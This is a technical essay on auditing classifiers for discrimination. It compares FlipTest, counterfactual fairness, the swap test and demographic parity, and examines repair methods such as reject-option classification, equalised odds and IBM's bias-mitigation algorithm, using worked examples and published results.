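Suppose three women have 2, 5 and 9 years of experience, and three men have 4, 7 and 12. Pairing them in order gives a total distance of 2² + 2² + 3² = 17. The woman with 5 years is closer to the man with 4, but pairing those two would raise the total to at least 35. An employer's model ignores sex and hires everyone with at least 6 years of experience. The only flip is in the pair with 5 and 7 years, where the model rejects the woman and hires the man.

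The three tests use different comparisons for this woman. For counterfactual fairness, the assumption in the table is that she would have had one more year of experience if she had been a man.

| Test | Comparison | Flip? | What the auditor needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test | The same record, with 5 years, marked as a man's | No | Nothing |
| Counterfactual fairness | Her record if she had been a man, with 6 years | Yes | A causal model |
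| FlipTest | Her counterpart, a man with 7 years | Yes | Records from both groups and a distance measure |

Exact pairing is slow with large samples and provides no counterparts for people outside the sample. The pairs can also change drastically when the sample changes. Black and colleagues therefore use a generative adversarial network, two neural networks trained against each other. One turns a woman's record into a man's, while the other learns to distinguish generated records from real ones. The training also penalises the first network for changing a record too much. The counterparts are artificial, but they should resemble real men more closely than records with only the sex changed.

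Black and colleagues measured how many false flips this approximation causes by testing a model whose inputs had the same distribution in both groups. With unlimited data, exact pairing would have produced no flips. The network produced 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other among 10,000 people, even though they had chosen an unusually complicated model to magnify the network's errors.

### Why these flips add up to the parity gap

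Black and colleagues prove that with exact pairing, the flips in the two directions balance if and only if the groups have equal selection rates. Suppose there are n women and n men. Let B be the number of pairs in which the model hires both people, F⁺ the number in which it hires only the woman, and F⁻ the number in which it hires only the man. The model hires B + F⁺ women and, because each man belongs to exactly one pair, B + F⁻ men. The parity gap is therefore

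(F⁻ − F⁺)/n.

In the swap test, the net flip rate equals only the direct part of the gap, because each woman keeps her other features. In FlipTest, her male counterpart has his own experience, income and hair length, so the net difference also includes the composition part. In the example with three pairs, the model hires two men and one woman. The direct part is zero because the model does not use sex, but FlipTest's single flip accounts for the whole gap of one in three.

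FlipTest's net difference therefore adds no information beyond the selection rates. Matching women with men at random, rather than optimally, would give the same net difference, as long as everyone appeared in exactly one pair.

The quality of the pairing affects which people get flagged and how many. If a model hires half of each group, random pairing would produce flips in about half of the pairs, most of them meaningless. The distance measure is supposed to prevent this, but the auditor has to decide how much hair length counts relative to a year of experience. The same problem arises in Dwork's version of individual fairness.

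### What FlipTest found

A hiring experiment with invented data best illustrates what FlipTest adds. Zachary Lipton and colleagues had created a dataset with two features, work experience and hair length, to criticise a training method that equalises hiring rates. Black and colleagues used that method to train a model on 10,000 women and 10,000 men, then tested it on the same number of new applicants.

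The model hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 1.11, which passes the two-sided test. It also passes the swap test, because it does not receive sex as an input. But FlipTest found 715 women whom the model rejected although it hired their counterparts, and 1,215 whom it hired although it rejected their counterparts. Both numbers are far higher than those in the test for false flips.

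The net difference of 500 women, or 5% of them, does not match the three-point gap in hiring rates. With exact pairing it would have been about 300. The artificial counterparts were slightly less successful than real men, with about 25% getting jobs instead of 27%. When Black and colleagues turned men into women instead, the two counts were 774 and 1,075, which differ by 301. (An appendix reverses the labels on the original two counts, but only the version in the main text fits the higher hiring rate for women.)

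The flips also show how the model equalised the rates. It gave slightly more weight to hair length (1.4) than to work experience (1.2), which raised the scores of long-haired applicants, most of whom were women. The 1,215 advantaged women had much longer hair and slightly less experience than the men the network paired them with. The 715 disadvantaged women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, but much less experience than their male counterparts. An employer could therefore defend many of these 715 rejections. A flip does not prove discrimination, so Black and colleagues are right to treat flips as a reason to investigate further.

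FlipTest also examines a deliberately biased model. The model used records from a Chicago police programme that estimated people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and it relied only on age and narcotics arrests. Of the 3,683 black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 black people it marked as low risk had white counterparts whom it marked as high risk. Within the flipped pairs, narcotics arrests differed most, so FlipTest correctly identified the source of the bias.

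Pairing works less well when the groups are very different. In another test on the Chicago data, Black and colleagues compared only people whom the original police scores put at high risk. The 629 white people were all quite young, while the 5,335 black people varied more in age. The network therefore matched some older black people with much younger white counterparts. The model marked these counterparts as high risk because they were young, which probably explains many of the 102 flips that seemed to favour black people.

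In a simulation of criminal records, the result of the audit depended on which group differences the auditor accepted as legitimate. One group averaged three prior arrests and the other averaged one. The model marked people with two or more arrests as high risk, people with none as low risk, and people with one at random. FairTest, an older tool, compares people with similar numbers of arrests. It found no subgroup with a stronger disparity than the population as a whole. FlipTest compares people at similar positions within their own groups, so it paired people with different numbers of arrests. It found 2,572 flips among 10,000 people, all in the same direction. Black and colleagues recommend FairTest's comparison if arrests are a good reason to expect reoffending. If arrests mainly reflect where the police patrol, FlipTest's comparison makes more sense.

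### The law-school comparison

Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with counterfactual fairness, using the law-school data and causal model from Kusner and colleagues. In that model, an applicant's undergraduate grades and admission-test score depend on race, sex and an unobserved level of knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. The classifier they tested predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be in the top half.

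Changing black applicants' race in the causal model and recalculating their grades and test scores produced 811 flips, while FlipTest produced 835. With both methods, every flip moved an applicant from the bottom half to the top half, and test scores changed more than undergraduate grades. Black and colleagues conclude that FlipTest can give nearly identical results without a causal model.

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier put no black applicants in the top half, so every flip had to go the same way, and each total is just the number of white versions it put there. The two methods could produce similar totals while disagreeing about which applicants flip. The black applicants FlipTest flipped did tend to have higher grades and test scores. The methods should also diverge when a feature is correlated with race but not caused by it, because FlipTest changes that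 feature and the causal method does not.

### Does counterfactual fairness amount to equal selection rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. Demographic parity means that a model's outputs have the same distribution in every group, which for yes-or-no decisions means equal selection rates. If the two standards were always equivalent, the per-person test of counterfactual fairness could never disagree with a group test of equal selection rates.

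A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background factors it uses are independent of the protected attribute. Changing someone's group would not change their prediction, so if the background factors have the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for university admissions, assuming that no hidden factor influences both the applicant's sex and the other variables. Under that assumption, unequal admission rates are enough to show that a process is not counterfactually fair. A university that ignores sex but admits women at a lower rate because they apply to more competitive departments would therefore fail counterfactual fairness, even though it would pass the swap test.

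The result fails when a feature is associated with the attribute for some other reason. For example, if white defendants are older on average but race does not cause age, a risk model can use age and still be counterfactually fair. Changing a defendant's race would leave their age and prediction unchanged, but white defendants would still get low scores more often. Plečko and Bareinboim call this the spurious effect in their three-way split.

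Rosenblatt and Witter's argument in the other direction is more controversial. They start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define each person's background factor, u, as that predictor's output, so u has the same distribution in every group. A new predictor that returns u is counterfactually fair, because changing a person's group in this causal model does not change their u.

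Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a real cause. For example, the bank that approves only long credit histories in one group and only short ones in the other approves half of each group, so its decisions count as counterfactually fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction. But if group membership does not affect credit history, changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision.

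Silva's own counterexample is abstract, but test scores can illustrate it. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the model measures how far each person is above or below their own group's average:

ŷ = (x − μ_d)/σ_d,

where μ_d and σ_d are the group's mean and standard deviation. These outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. Now take a woman who is two standard deviations above the women's average. Whether she would have been equally far above the men's average as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between people's scores as women and their scores as men. If ρ = 1, she would have had the same standing and the model is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, her expected standing as a man is only one standard deviation above average, and the model is not counterfactually fair. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody has both scores.

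Silva is right about the logic. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed, and say their result covers cases where they can choose the model themselves. But counterfactual fairness gets its meaning from the choice of causal model. If an auditor can choose any model after seeing the predictions, the test does not limit how a bank treats individuals beyond requiring equal rates across groups.

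Rosenblatt and Witter also used the law-school data to compare the causal methods of Kusner and colleagues with a simple method that moves each person to the same percentile in the whole population as they had in their own group. The simple method and the causal method that estimates each applicant's knowledge each produced similar predictions across groups, but they ranked 40 randomly chosen black men very differently. Demographic parity does not determine which members of a group get ahead, which would matter a great deal to an applicant.

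Another causal method uses the part of each applicant's grades and test score that race and sex do not predict. It was supposed to be counterfactually fair, but its predictions differed strongly between groups (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Silva replies that such a result is meaningless if the causal model is wrong. That is a reasonable defence of the definition of counterfactual fairness, but it does not help a bank that cannot tell whether its causal model is right.

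### Image classifiers that pass one test and fail the other

Tests on photographs provide evidence that the two kinds of fairness can diverge. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used an AI image editor to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs. The editor changed features such as facial hair, jawline and skin texture, and was supposed to leave everything else alone. After human reviewers removed poor edits, 230 images remained from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The classifiers predicted whether the person was blond in the CelebA images and smiling in the LFW images.

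The group measure in this study compares men and women whose photographs have the same correct answer. It is the largest difference in how often the classifier gives the two groups a particular answer, not the gap in selection rates. The table shows results for ordinary training, for training that rewards the classifier for treating the original and edited images alike, and for a method that Jung and colleagues designed to improve both measures.

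| Collection | Training | Accuracy | Predictions that flip | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| CelebA | Matching edited images | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |
| CelebA | Combined method | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |
| LFW | Ordinary | 90.85% | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| LFW | Matching edited images | 89.77% | 9.20% | 8.74 |
| LFW | Combined method | 89.26% | 7.94% | 1.88 |

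Training on matched images reduced the flips by three-quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the group gap grew slightly on both. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with sex but are not caused by it, such as hair length. The edited images kept the original hair length, so the classifier could rely less on jawlines and beards and more on hair. When they edited hair length in CelebA photographs, 20.37% of the predictions from the classifier trained on matched images changed, compared with 15.27% for the ordinary classifier.

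Their combined method trains a new classifier to imitate an ordinary one while depending less on hair length. For each pair of images, the new classifier is trained to match the average of the ordinary classifier's internal representations of the original and the edited version. This reduced the share of predictions that changed with hair length to 10.85%, and the group gap fell sharply. Accuracy also fell, by about 2.5 points on CelebA and 1.6 on LFW.

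The study is good evidence that reducing flips does not necessarily reduce a group disparity. The exact flip rates are less certain, since 2.53% of 230 images is only about six. Which predictions counted as flips also depended on what the editors and reviewers treated as part of a person's sex. Jung and colleagues accepted edits that changed makeup, because their software tended to remove it when making women look like men, but they treated hair length as a separate feature.

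### Can sex or race change on its own?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex cannot be separated from its supposed effects. Causal models require modularity, meaning that a researcher could change one cause without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of a separate Catholic property. In their view, sex as a social status likewise consists partly of facts such as more men than women applying to study mathematics.

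They use attached earlobes to explain why this matters morally. An admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be much more serious. An analysis that isolates the effect of sex by removing such social patterns therefore removes the reason for caring about sex discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, concludes that nobody can detect discrimination from a causal comparison without a moral theory of what is fair.

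A common reply is that the cause of discrimination is how people perceive someone's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that the same problem arises for perceptions of race, because they are closely tied to perceptions of names and education.

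Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a higher-level description of more specific features. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, and an experimenter can turn that object blue only by changing its specific shade. Similarly, a researcher can change race by changing some of the features that constitute it. This answers the claim that race can't be a cause, but the researcher must still decide which features to change. Mossé and colleagues imagine sending a man and a woman to the same job interviews, both in makeup and skirts. Although the two are dressed alike, an employer who rejects the man may be reacting to norms about how men should dress. Whether the experiment should hold clothing fixed is partly a moral question.

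The swap test avoids much of this difficulty because it changes an entry in a record, not a person. An auditor can compare the model's two outputs without settling what sex or race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe the direct effect of sex on admissions in a similar way, by imagining that everyone had to report the same sex on the application form. Their objection does not make a flip rate wrong as a description of the model, but it is a reason not to treat a flip rate of zero as proof that the model does not discriminate by sex. The model may still penalise women for features that are part of what being a woman means in their society.

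The objection is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires distinguishing the attribute from its effects. FlipTest does not require this, but its distance measure still depends on which differences between men and women the auditor considers important.

A decision that flips when only the protected attribute changes also needs interpretation. If a bank refuses a woman but would approve the same application from a man, her income and savings cannot explain the difference. But the insurer that subtracts 2 from some drivers' scores fails the swap test because it is correcting for a misleading feature. Before removing the protected attribute from a model, an auditor needs to find out whether the model uses it to penalise people or to correct for bias in the other data.

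## Repairing a model for one test or for both

If a bank removes sex from its model and then forces the approval rates of men and women closer together, its decisions can start to depend on sex again. This is because the parity gap is the sum of the net flip rate (N) and the composition part (C), so the rates are equal only if N = −C. C is positive when the privileged group gets more approvals because of its other features. To equalise the rates, the bank must then either make N negative, by favouring unprivileged applicants directly, or shrink C by changing how the model uses the other features.

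The bank that approves everyone with a long credit history approves 600 of 1,000 privileged applicants and 300 of 1,000 unprivileged ones. Changing only an applicant's group flips no decision, and the disparate-impact ratio is 0.5. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without refusing anyone it now approves, the bank has to approve another 180 unprivileged applicants, all with shorter histories. It would refuse all 180 if they were privileged, so the flip rate among unprivileged applicants rises from zero to 18%.

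Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a general argument that this must happen. They consider a repair that adjusts each person's prediction using only the original prediction and the person's group. If the predictions are distributed differently in the two groups, the repair can equalise the distributions only by adjusting some prediction differently in each group, unless it gives everybody the same outcome. Two people from different groups with the same original prediction can then get different results, and they conclude that people with identical features do too.

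That last step doesn't always follow. Suppose a model deducts 0.1 from every woman's score and the groups are otherwise alike. Adding 0.1 back treats men and women with equal original scores differently, but it gives men and women with identical features the same result. This repair fixes both measures because the whole gap came from the model's use of sex. The conflict arises when the composition part of the gap is not zero.

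### Separate thresholds or group-blind training

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) compare two ways to equalise selection rates. They say a model has treatment parity if it does not receive the protected attribute, and impact parity if it selects the same share of each group. They took these names from discrimination law but warn that a model can have either property and still break the law that inspired it.

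A bank can reach impact parity openly by giving up treatment parity and setting a lower threshold for women than for men. It can also try to achieve both with a training method that uses each person's sex to measure and reduce the gap in approval rates during training. The finished model does not use sex, so it can change those rates only through proxies for sex.

Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a given ratio or gap. Refusing an applicant who has a 48% chance of repaying is a mistake with probability 0.48, and approving her is a mistake with probability 0.52, so approving her adds only 0.04 expected mistakes. Approving someone with a 20% chance adds 0.60. The way to close a gap with the fewest added mistakes is therefore to approve the refused women with the highest chances of repaying and refuse the approved men with the lowest, which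 amounts to moving each group's threshold. A group-blind model can raise women's approval rate only by favouring features that are more common among women, so it also approves some men who have those features and passes over some women who don't. At the same selection rates, it can never be more accurate than separate thresholds.

The proof assumes the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. It also measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, which is a poor standard if those outcomes reflect past prejudice.

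Lipton and colleagues also object to who gains and who loses under a group-blind model. In their invented hiring data, which Black and colleagues later used to test FlipTest, the group-blind model favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, although the average was 5 years for women and 11 for men. Separate thresholds for men and women would have kept the most experienced women at the top of the women's ranking.

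Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. The data covered about 9,000 students over 11 years, and men and women had almost equal admission rates. To create a bias, the researchers changed the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to "rejected". They then trained an ordinary model and a group-blind model designed to reduce the gap. The other features revealed little about sex (a model that predicted sex from them had an AUC of 0.59), but the group-blind training still relied on them. It changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection. Five of those 43 students were women whose records resembled men's, even though the repair was meant to help women.

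The ordinary model had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.714. Group-blind training could raise it to 0.776 at most, while separate thresholds reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, a negligible difference. The greater advantage of separate thresholds was that they could bring the ratio to about 1 while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The differences were larger on most of the five public datasets that Lipton and colleagues tested. In the table, the thresholds have the same accuracy as the group-blind model.

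| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Original ratio | After group-blind training | With separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Earns over $50,000 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Marketing | Customer subscribes | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit cards | Customer defaults | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employees | Employee leaves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customers | Customer leaves | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

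The credit-card comparison makes the thresholds look better than they are. Group-blind training cut accuracy there from 82% to 74%, so the thresholds could also lose eight points. In the last three rows, the predicted outcome is not one a person would want from a decision, so these rows measure how well each method can change a ratio more than how fairly it treats people.

### The case for group-blind methods

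One reason to use group-blind training is legal. Its developers assume that the law may forbid a model to use sex or race as an input, even to reduce a disparity. American lenders have the same concern. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many separate the staff who build a credit model from those who check it for disparities and may then correct them. Some finish the best-performing model before analysing its impact on different groups. The study's participants reported that regulators have generally accepted their procedures.

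There is also a moral reason. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) points out that an applicant who must meet a higher threshold than another for the same loan may feel wronged because of their race. No applicant can make that complaint about a group-blind model, since changing the race on the application would not change the decision.

Lipton and colleagues reply that the difference may be only formal. If the other features x completely reveal a person's sex d, so that d = g(x), a group-blind model can copy any rule f(x, d) by calculating f(x, g(x)). It could apply a lower threshold to women and still have a flip rate of zero. Developers would also have a reason to add features that predict sex but not repayment, because such features would help training close the gap. Separate thresholds are at least visible, so policymakers can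 debate how far apart they should be.

Ignoring group membership can also lead to worse choices. Wu and colleagues cite an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented members of a minority study science and engineering, while the less talented go into finance. In the rest of the population, the reverse is true. An employer that ignores group membership will learn from the majority to prefer finance graduates, and so hire the minority's weaker candidates.

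These objections are weaker when the original model already relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome. Training it to rely less on that feature can reduce the disparity without penalising well-qualified people. In the hiring data, however, past employers had ignored hair length, and the repair caused the model to use it.

A bank or employer that can accept more applicants has the simpler group-blind option of lowering the cutoff for everyone. In the earlier hiring test example, lowering the pass mark from 60 to 50 met the four-fifths threshold. Everyone who passed before still passes, and no decision depends on group membership. But many more people pass in both groups, so this doesn't help an employer with a fixed number of jobs.

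### Reject-option classification

Other methods leave the model alone and change its decisions afterwards. Reject-option classification changes the decisions about which the model is least certain. With a threshold of 0.5, the method takes everyone whose score is within a margin θ of it:

|ŷ_S − 0.5| < θ.

Inside this band, it approves every unprivileged person and refuses every privileged person. It leaves all other decisions unchanged. Lohia and colleagues describe this as giving unprivileged people the benefit of the doubt. The user can adjust θ until the ratio reaches its target.

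This is equivalent to using two thresholds, 0.5 − θ for unprivileged people and 0.5 + θ for privileged people. If the original model is group-blind, the repair raises the flip rate from zero to the share of people in the band, because everyone in the band now flips and nobody else does.

If the original model uses d, the repair can reduce flips or add them. For the logistic model σ(w·x + αd), let k be the log-odds of a score of 0.5 + θ, so that σ(k) = 0.5 + θ. The repaired model approves an unprivileged person when w·x is above −k, and a privileged person when w·x is at least k − α. Only people between these two limits flip, and the distance between them is

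|2k − α|.

Before the repair, k is 0 and the distance is α. The distance shrinks as θ grows and reaches zero at k = α/2. It then grows again, but the flips go the other way, and unprivileged people benefit from their group. Beyond k = α, the distance is larger than it was before the repair. For α = 0.5, a margin of about 0.06 removes every flip, and a margin above 0.12 leaves a wider range of people who flip than before the repair.

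A user who adjusts θ to reach a disparate-impact ratio of 0.8 has no reason to stop at the margin that removes flips. If most of the parity gap comes from composition, reaching 0.8 will require a much wider margin than removing flips does.

### Equalised odds and random decisions

Equalised-odds post-processing aims to give both groups the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The method sorts people into four categories by group and original decision, calculates a probability of reversal for each category, and then reverses decisions at random within the category with that probability.

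Equal error rates don't guarantee a good disparate-impact ratio. Suppose that 60% of men and 30% of women would repay, and that a bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their sex. Its error rates are equal, but it approves 56% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.68.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of this method that works on scores and gives each group two thresholds. It refuses people below the lower threshold, approves people above the upper one, and gives everyone in between the same fixed chance of approval. The randomness is needed because scores usually predict repayment better for some groups than for others, so a single threshold per group may not be able to equalise error rates without approving or refusing everybody. The randomness makes decisions about the better-predicted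 groups less accurate, until their error rates match those of the worst-predicted group.

Small and colleagues applied the method to American credit scores and found that it treated similar people very differently:

- White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default.
- A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance at all, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.
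- Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which the method never offered to any white applicant, and no black applicant had a 50% chance.

Small and colleagues propose replacing the fixed chance with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. With these curves, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 was 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and error rates stayed almost equal across groups. This is a clear improvement for people of the same race with similar scores. But each race still has its own curve, so two applicants with the same score can have different chances because of their race. Small and colleagues accept this because they don't count two people as similar if their protected attributes differ. Their method improves individual fairness in Dwork's sense but isn't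 designed to pass the swap test.

Random decisions also make the swap test unreliable. Suppose a record has a 50% chance of approval when the applicant is listed as white and a 97.2% chance when the applicant is listed as black. If an auditor queries the system once for each race, the two decisions will differ half the time, but they will also differ half the time if the auditor submits the white applicant's record twice. The auditor has to compare the chances of approval, which may take many queries per person if the system reports only decisions.

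### IBM's algorithm for both measures

Lohia and colleagues designed their 2018 algorithm to improve the flip rate and the ratio together. Because the ratio doesn't depend on who within each group gets approval, they were free to choose whose decisions to change, and they chose the people whom the model seems to treat worst because of their group. A bank would use the algorithm as follows:

1. It collects a validation set of applications, without needing to know who repaid. For each unprivileged applicant, it queries the model with d = 0 and d = 1 and calculates the soft bias score.
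2. It chooses a cut-off, τ, and marks the unprivileged applicants whose soft bias scores are above it. It sets τ so that the ratio for the whole validation set meets the target once the marked applicants receive the decisions they would get as privileged people.
3. It trains a second model, the detector, to predict from x whether an applicant would be marked.
4. When a new unprivileged applicant arrives, it runs the detector. If the detector flags the applicant, the bank replaces ŷ(x, 0) with ŷ(x, 1). All other decisions stay as they were, including those for privileged applicants.

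The bank could instead query the model twice for every new applicant and correct every flip. Lohia and colleagues prefer a detector because it needs fewer queries and because correcting every flip could push the disparate-impact ratio past its target.

Ranking people by soft bias score does not always put those who lost a loan first. Of the three women in the invented example, Beth has the highest score (0.35), but she gets the loan either way, so replacing her decision changes nothing. Ana was refused because of her sex, but the algorithm helps her only if τ is below her score of 0.04. Carla, whose score is −0.15, would lose her loan if the bank treated her as a man, but she keeps it if τ is positive. In a plain logistic model with a threshold of 0.5, this problem disappears because the people whose decisions flip have the highest scores.

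Lohia and colleagues tested the algorithm on six tasks, using two protected attributes from each of the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. Each of their 25 random splits used 60% of the data to train the original model, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They set a target ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 for their algorithm and for reject-option classification. Reject-option and equalised-odds post-processing needed the true outcomes in the validation data.

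With logistic regression, the detector's balanced accuracy, which averages its success on marked and unmarked people, was above 0.85 on all six tasks. With random forests the lowest figure was about 0.80. The comparison of the three repairs had mixed results:

| Measure | Result with logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | IBM's algorithm was lowest on German Credit and COMPAS, and reject-option was lowest on Adult |
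| Disparate-impact ratio | IBM's algorithm improved on the original model, but reject-option did better in five of six tasks |
| Balanced accuracy | IBM's algorithm stayed closest to the original model |

Equalised-odds post-processing did poorly on the disparate-impact ratio, as expected, since it targets a different measure. Both it and reject-option sometimes raised the flip rate, which IBM's algorithm never did. Reject-option succeeded on Adult but lowered accuracy. It may have worked there because the margin that improved the ratio also happened to cancel much of the model's use of sex and race.

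One of the six tasks used sex from the German Credit data, which do not record it reliably. The other five are better evidence, and the main pattern also follows from how the algorithm works.

### The ceiling on the repair

IBM's algorithm cannot raise the flip rate. If the detector flags a record, the repaired system gives it the decision ŷ(x, 1) whichever group is recorded, so the record no longer flips. If the detector does not flag it, its decision for each group stays the same, so it flips only if it flipped before the repair.

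But this also limits what the algorithm can do for the ratio. Each unprivileged person ends up with either ŷ(x, 0) or ŷ(x, 1), so the best possible result for them is the larger of the two. Privileged people's decisions never change. The ratio after the repair therefore cannot exceed

E[max(ŷ(X, 0), ŷ(X, 1)) | D = 0] / E[ŷ(X, 1) | D = 1].

The top line is the share of unprivileged people whom the original model would approve under at least one value of d. If all flips favour the privileged group, as in a plain logistic model with α above 0, this is the share it would approve with d = 1. The ceiling is then

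1 − C/r₁,

where r₁ is the privileged group's selection rate. The repair can remove the direct part of the gap but not the composition part, so it can reach a ratio of 0.8 only if C is at most a fifth of r₁.

The bank that approved 80% of men and 30% of women can raise its disparate-impact ratio to at most 0.625, whatever value of τ it sets. For the same reason, Barach's corrections raised the COMPAS ratio only to 0.703.

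Reject-option classification has no such ceiling, because it can approve unprivileged people whom the model would refuse under either value of d, and it can refuse privileged people whom the model had approved. Lohia and colleagues suggest that it did better on the ratio because it did not also have to reduce individual bias. The ceiling makes that explanation more precise, because the ratio can exceed it only through at least one of these two kinds of decision.

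With a group-blind model, replacing ŷ(x, 0) with ŷ(x, 1) changes nothing, so the algorithm can't raise the bank's disparate-impact ratio above its starting value. It is therefore useless to a bank whose disparity comes entirely from proxies.

It can also leave discrimination in place when the ratio looks good. In the earlier case where the two parts of the gap cancelled, the bank refused 100 qualified people because of their group, but the ratio was 1. Because the target ratio determines the cut-off, the algorithm need not mark any of them. To help them, the bank has to correct flips regardless of the ratio.

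### Repairing a model that the user can't query

IBM's algorithm requires running the model on altered records. Colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out often have only the model's outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six repairs under this limitation on 42,138 students, using records from an Ontario college. For IBM's algorithm, they trained a substitute logistic regression on the college's own data and used it to estimate how a different protected attribute would have changed each prediction.

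The adapted algorithm changed no predictions for gender, 86 for age and 706 for residency. All 706 were predictions for international students, because the adaptation treated the smallest group as unprivileged. But the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and only 75.6% of domestic students. The repair raised the international rate to 95.6%, so the domestic-to-international ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold.

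When McConvey and colleagues instead treated the group with the lower rate as unprivileged, the adapted algorithm changed nothing for residency. Reject-option classification had the same error with the smallest group, but once corrected, it reduced the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points.

This is evidence about the adaptation, not the original algorithm, which requires the user to say which group is unprivileged and queries the real model. It does show how easily a repair can go wrong when software decides which group is unprivileged. A prediction of success also may not be the favourable outcome here, since advisers contact only the students the model predicts will fail. After the repair, the model wrongly predicted success for 77.3% of the international students who did not complete their programmes on time, up from 56.3%. Those students would have been less likely to get help.

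### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made repairs simpler and has given some of them formal guarantees, but it has not removed the trade-off. Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for research that deals with group and individual fairness together and kept 15 works. Most add two penalties to the training objective, one for group disparities and one for treating similar people differently:

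prediction loss + λ_G(group penalty) + λ_I(individual penalty).

The developer chooses the weights λ_G and λ_I, which determine how much each penalty counts. By trying different weights, the developer can see how much of one kind of fairness the model would lose as it gained more of the other. Sometimes both improve together, as they did when Jung and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely less on both sex and hair length.

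Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a much simpler repair, which averages the two scores from the swap test:

(ŷ_S(x, 0) + ŷ_S(x, 1))/2.

The average is the same whichever group is recorded, so all flips disappear. The new score can be computed without knowing a person's group. The remaining parity gap is the composition part for the new model. Arévalo and Oliva prove that the gap disappears if the other features are independent of the protected attribute, but real groups rarely meet that condition. The table shows Arévalo and Oliva's parity gaps for logistic regression in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

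| Dataset and attribute | Original model | Averaged scores | Equalised odds | Reject-option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.7 (84.6%) | 11.6 (84.3%) | 9.1 (81.9%) | 4.6 (78.4%) |
| COMPAS, race | 23.6 (66.6%) | 16.3 (66.5%) | 3.3 (62.0%) | 2.2 (65.4%) |
| German Credit, age | 10.7 (74.2%) | 5.1 (73.8%) | 2.9 (71.9%) | −0.6 (68.4%) |

Averaging barely affected accuracy, but it left more than half of the gap on Adult and COMPAS. With a random forest on Adult, it reduced the gap only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. Reject-option nearly closed the gaps by treating the groups differently near the threshold, but it lost about six points of accuracy on Adult and German Credit. Arévalo and Oliva don't report flip rates for any of the methods, so we can't tell from their results how many new flips reject-option created.

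Averaging can also make a model less accurate if the model uses the attribute to correct a misleading feature. The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example predicted everyone's risk accurately by subtracting 2 from its predictions for members of the race that likes red cars. Averaging would subtract 1 from everyone's prediction, so the insurer would overcharge that race and undercharge everybody else.

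*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods with stronger guarantees for individuals. One searches for flips and changes the model's predictions so that people with the same non-protected features get the same outcome. Another, PROF (2025), repairs a trained neural network. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar inputs produce similar internal features, then solves an optimisation problem to find changes to the final layer that provably repair the network's decisions. A method that removes every flip can still leave the composition part of the gap, so a guarantee about individuals does not ensure an acceptable ratio.

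## Testing résumé screeners and language models by swapping details

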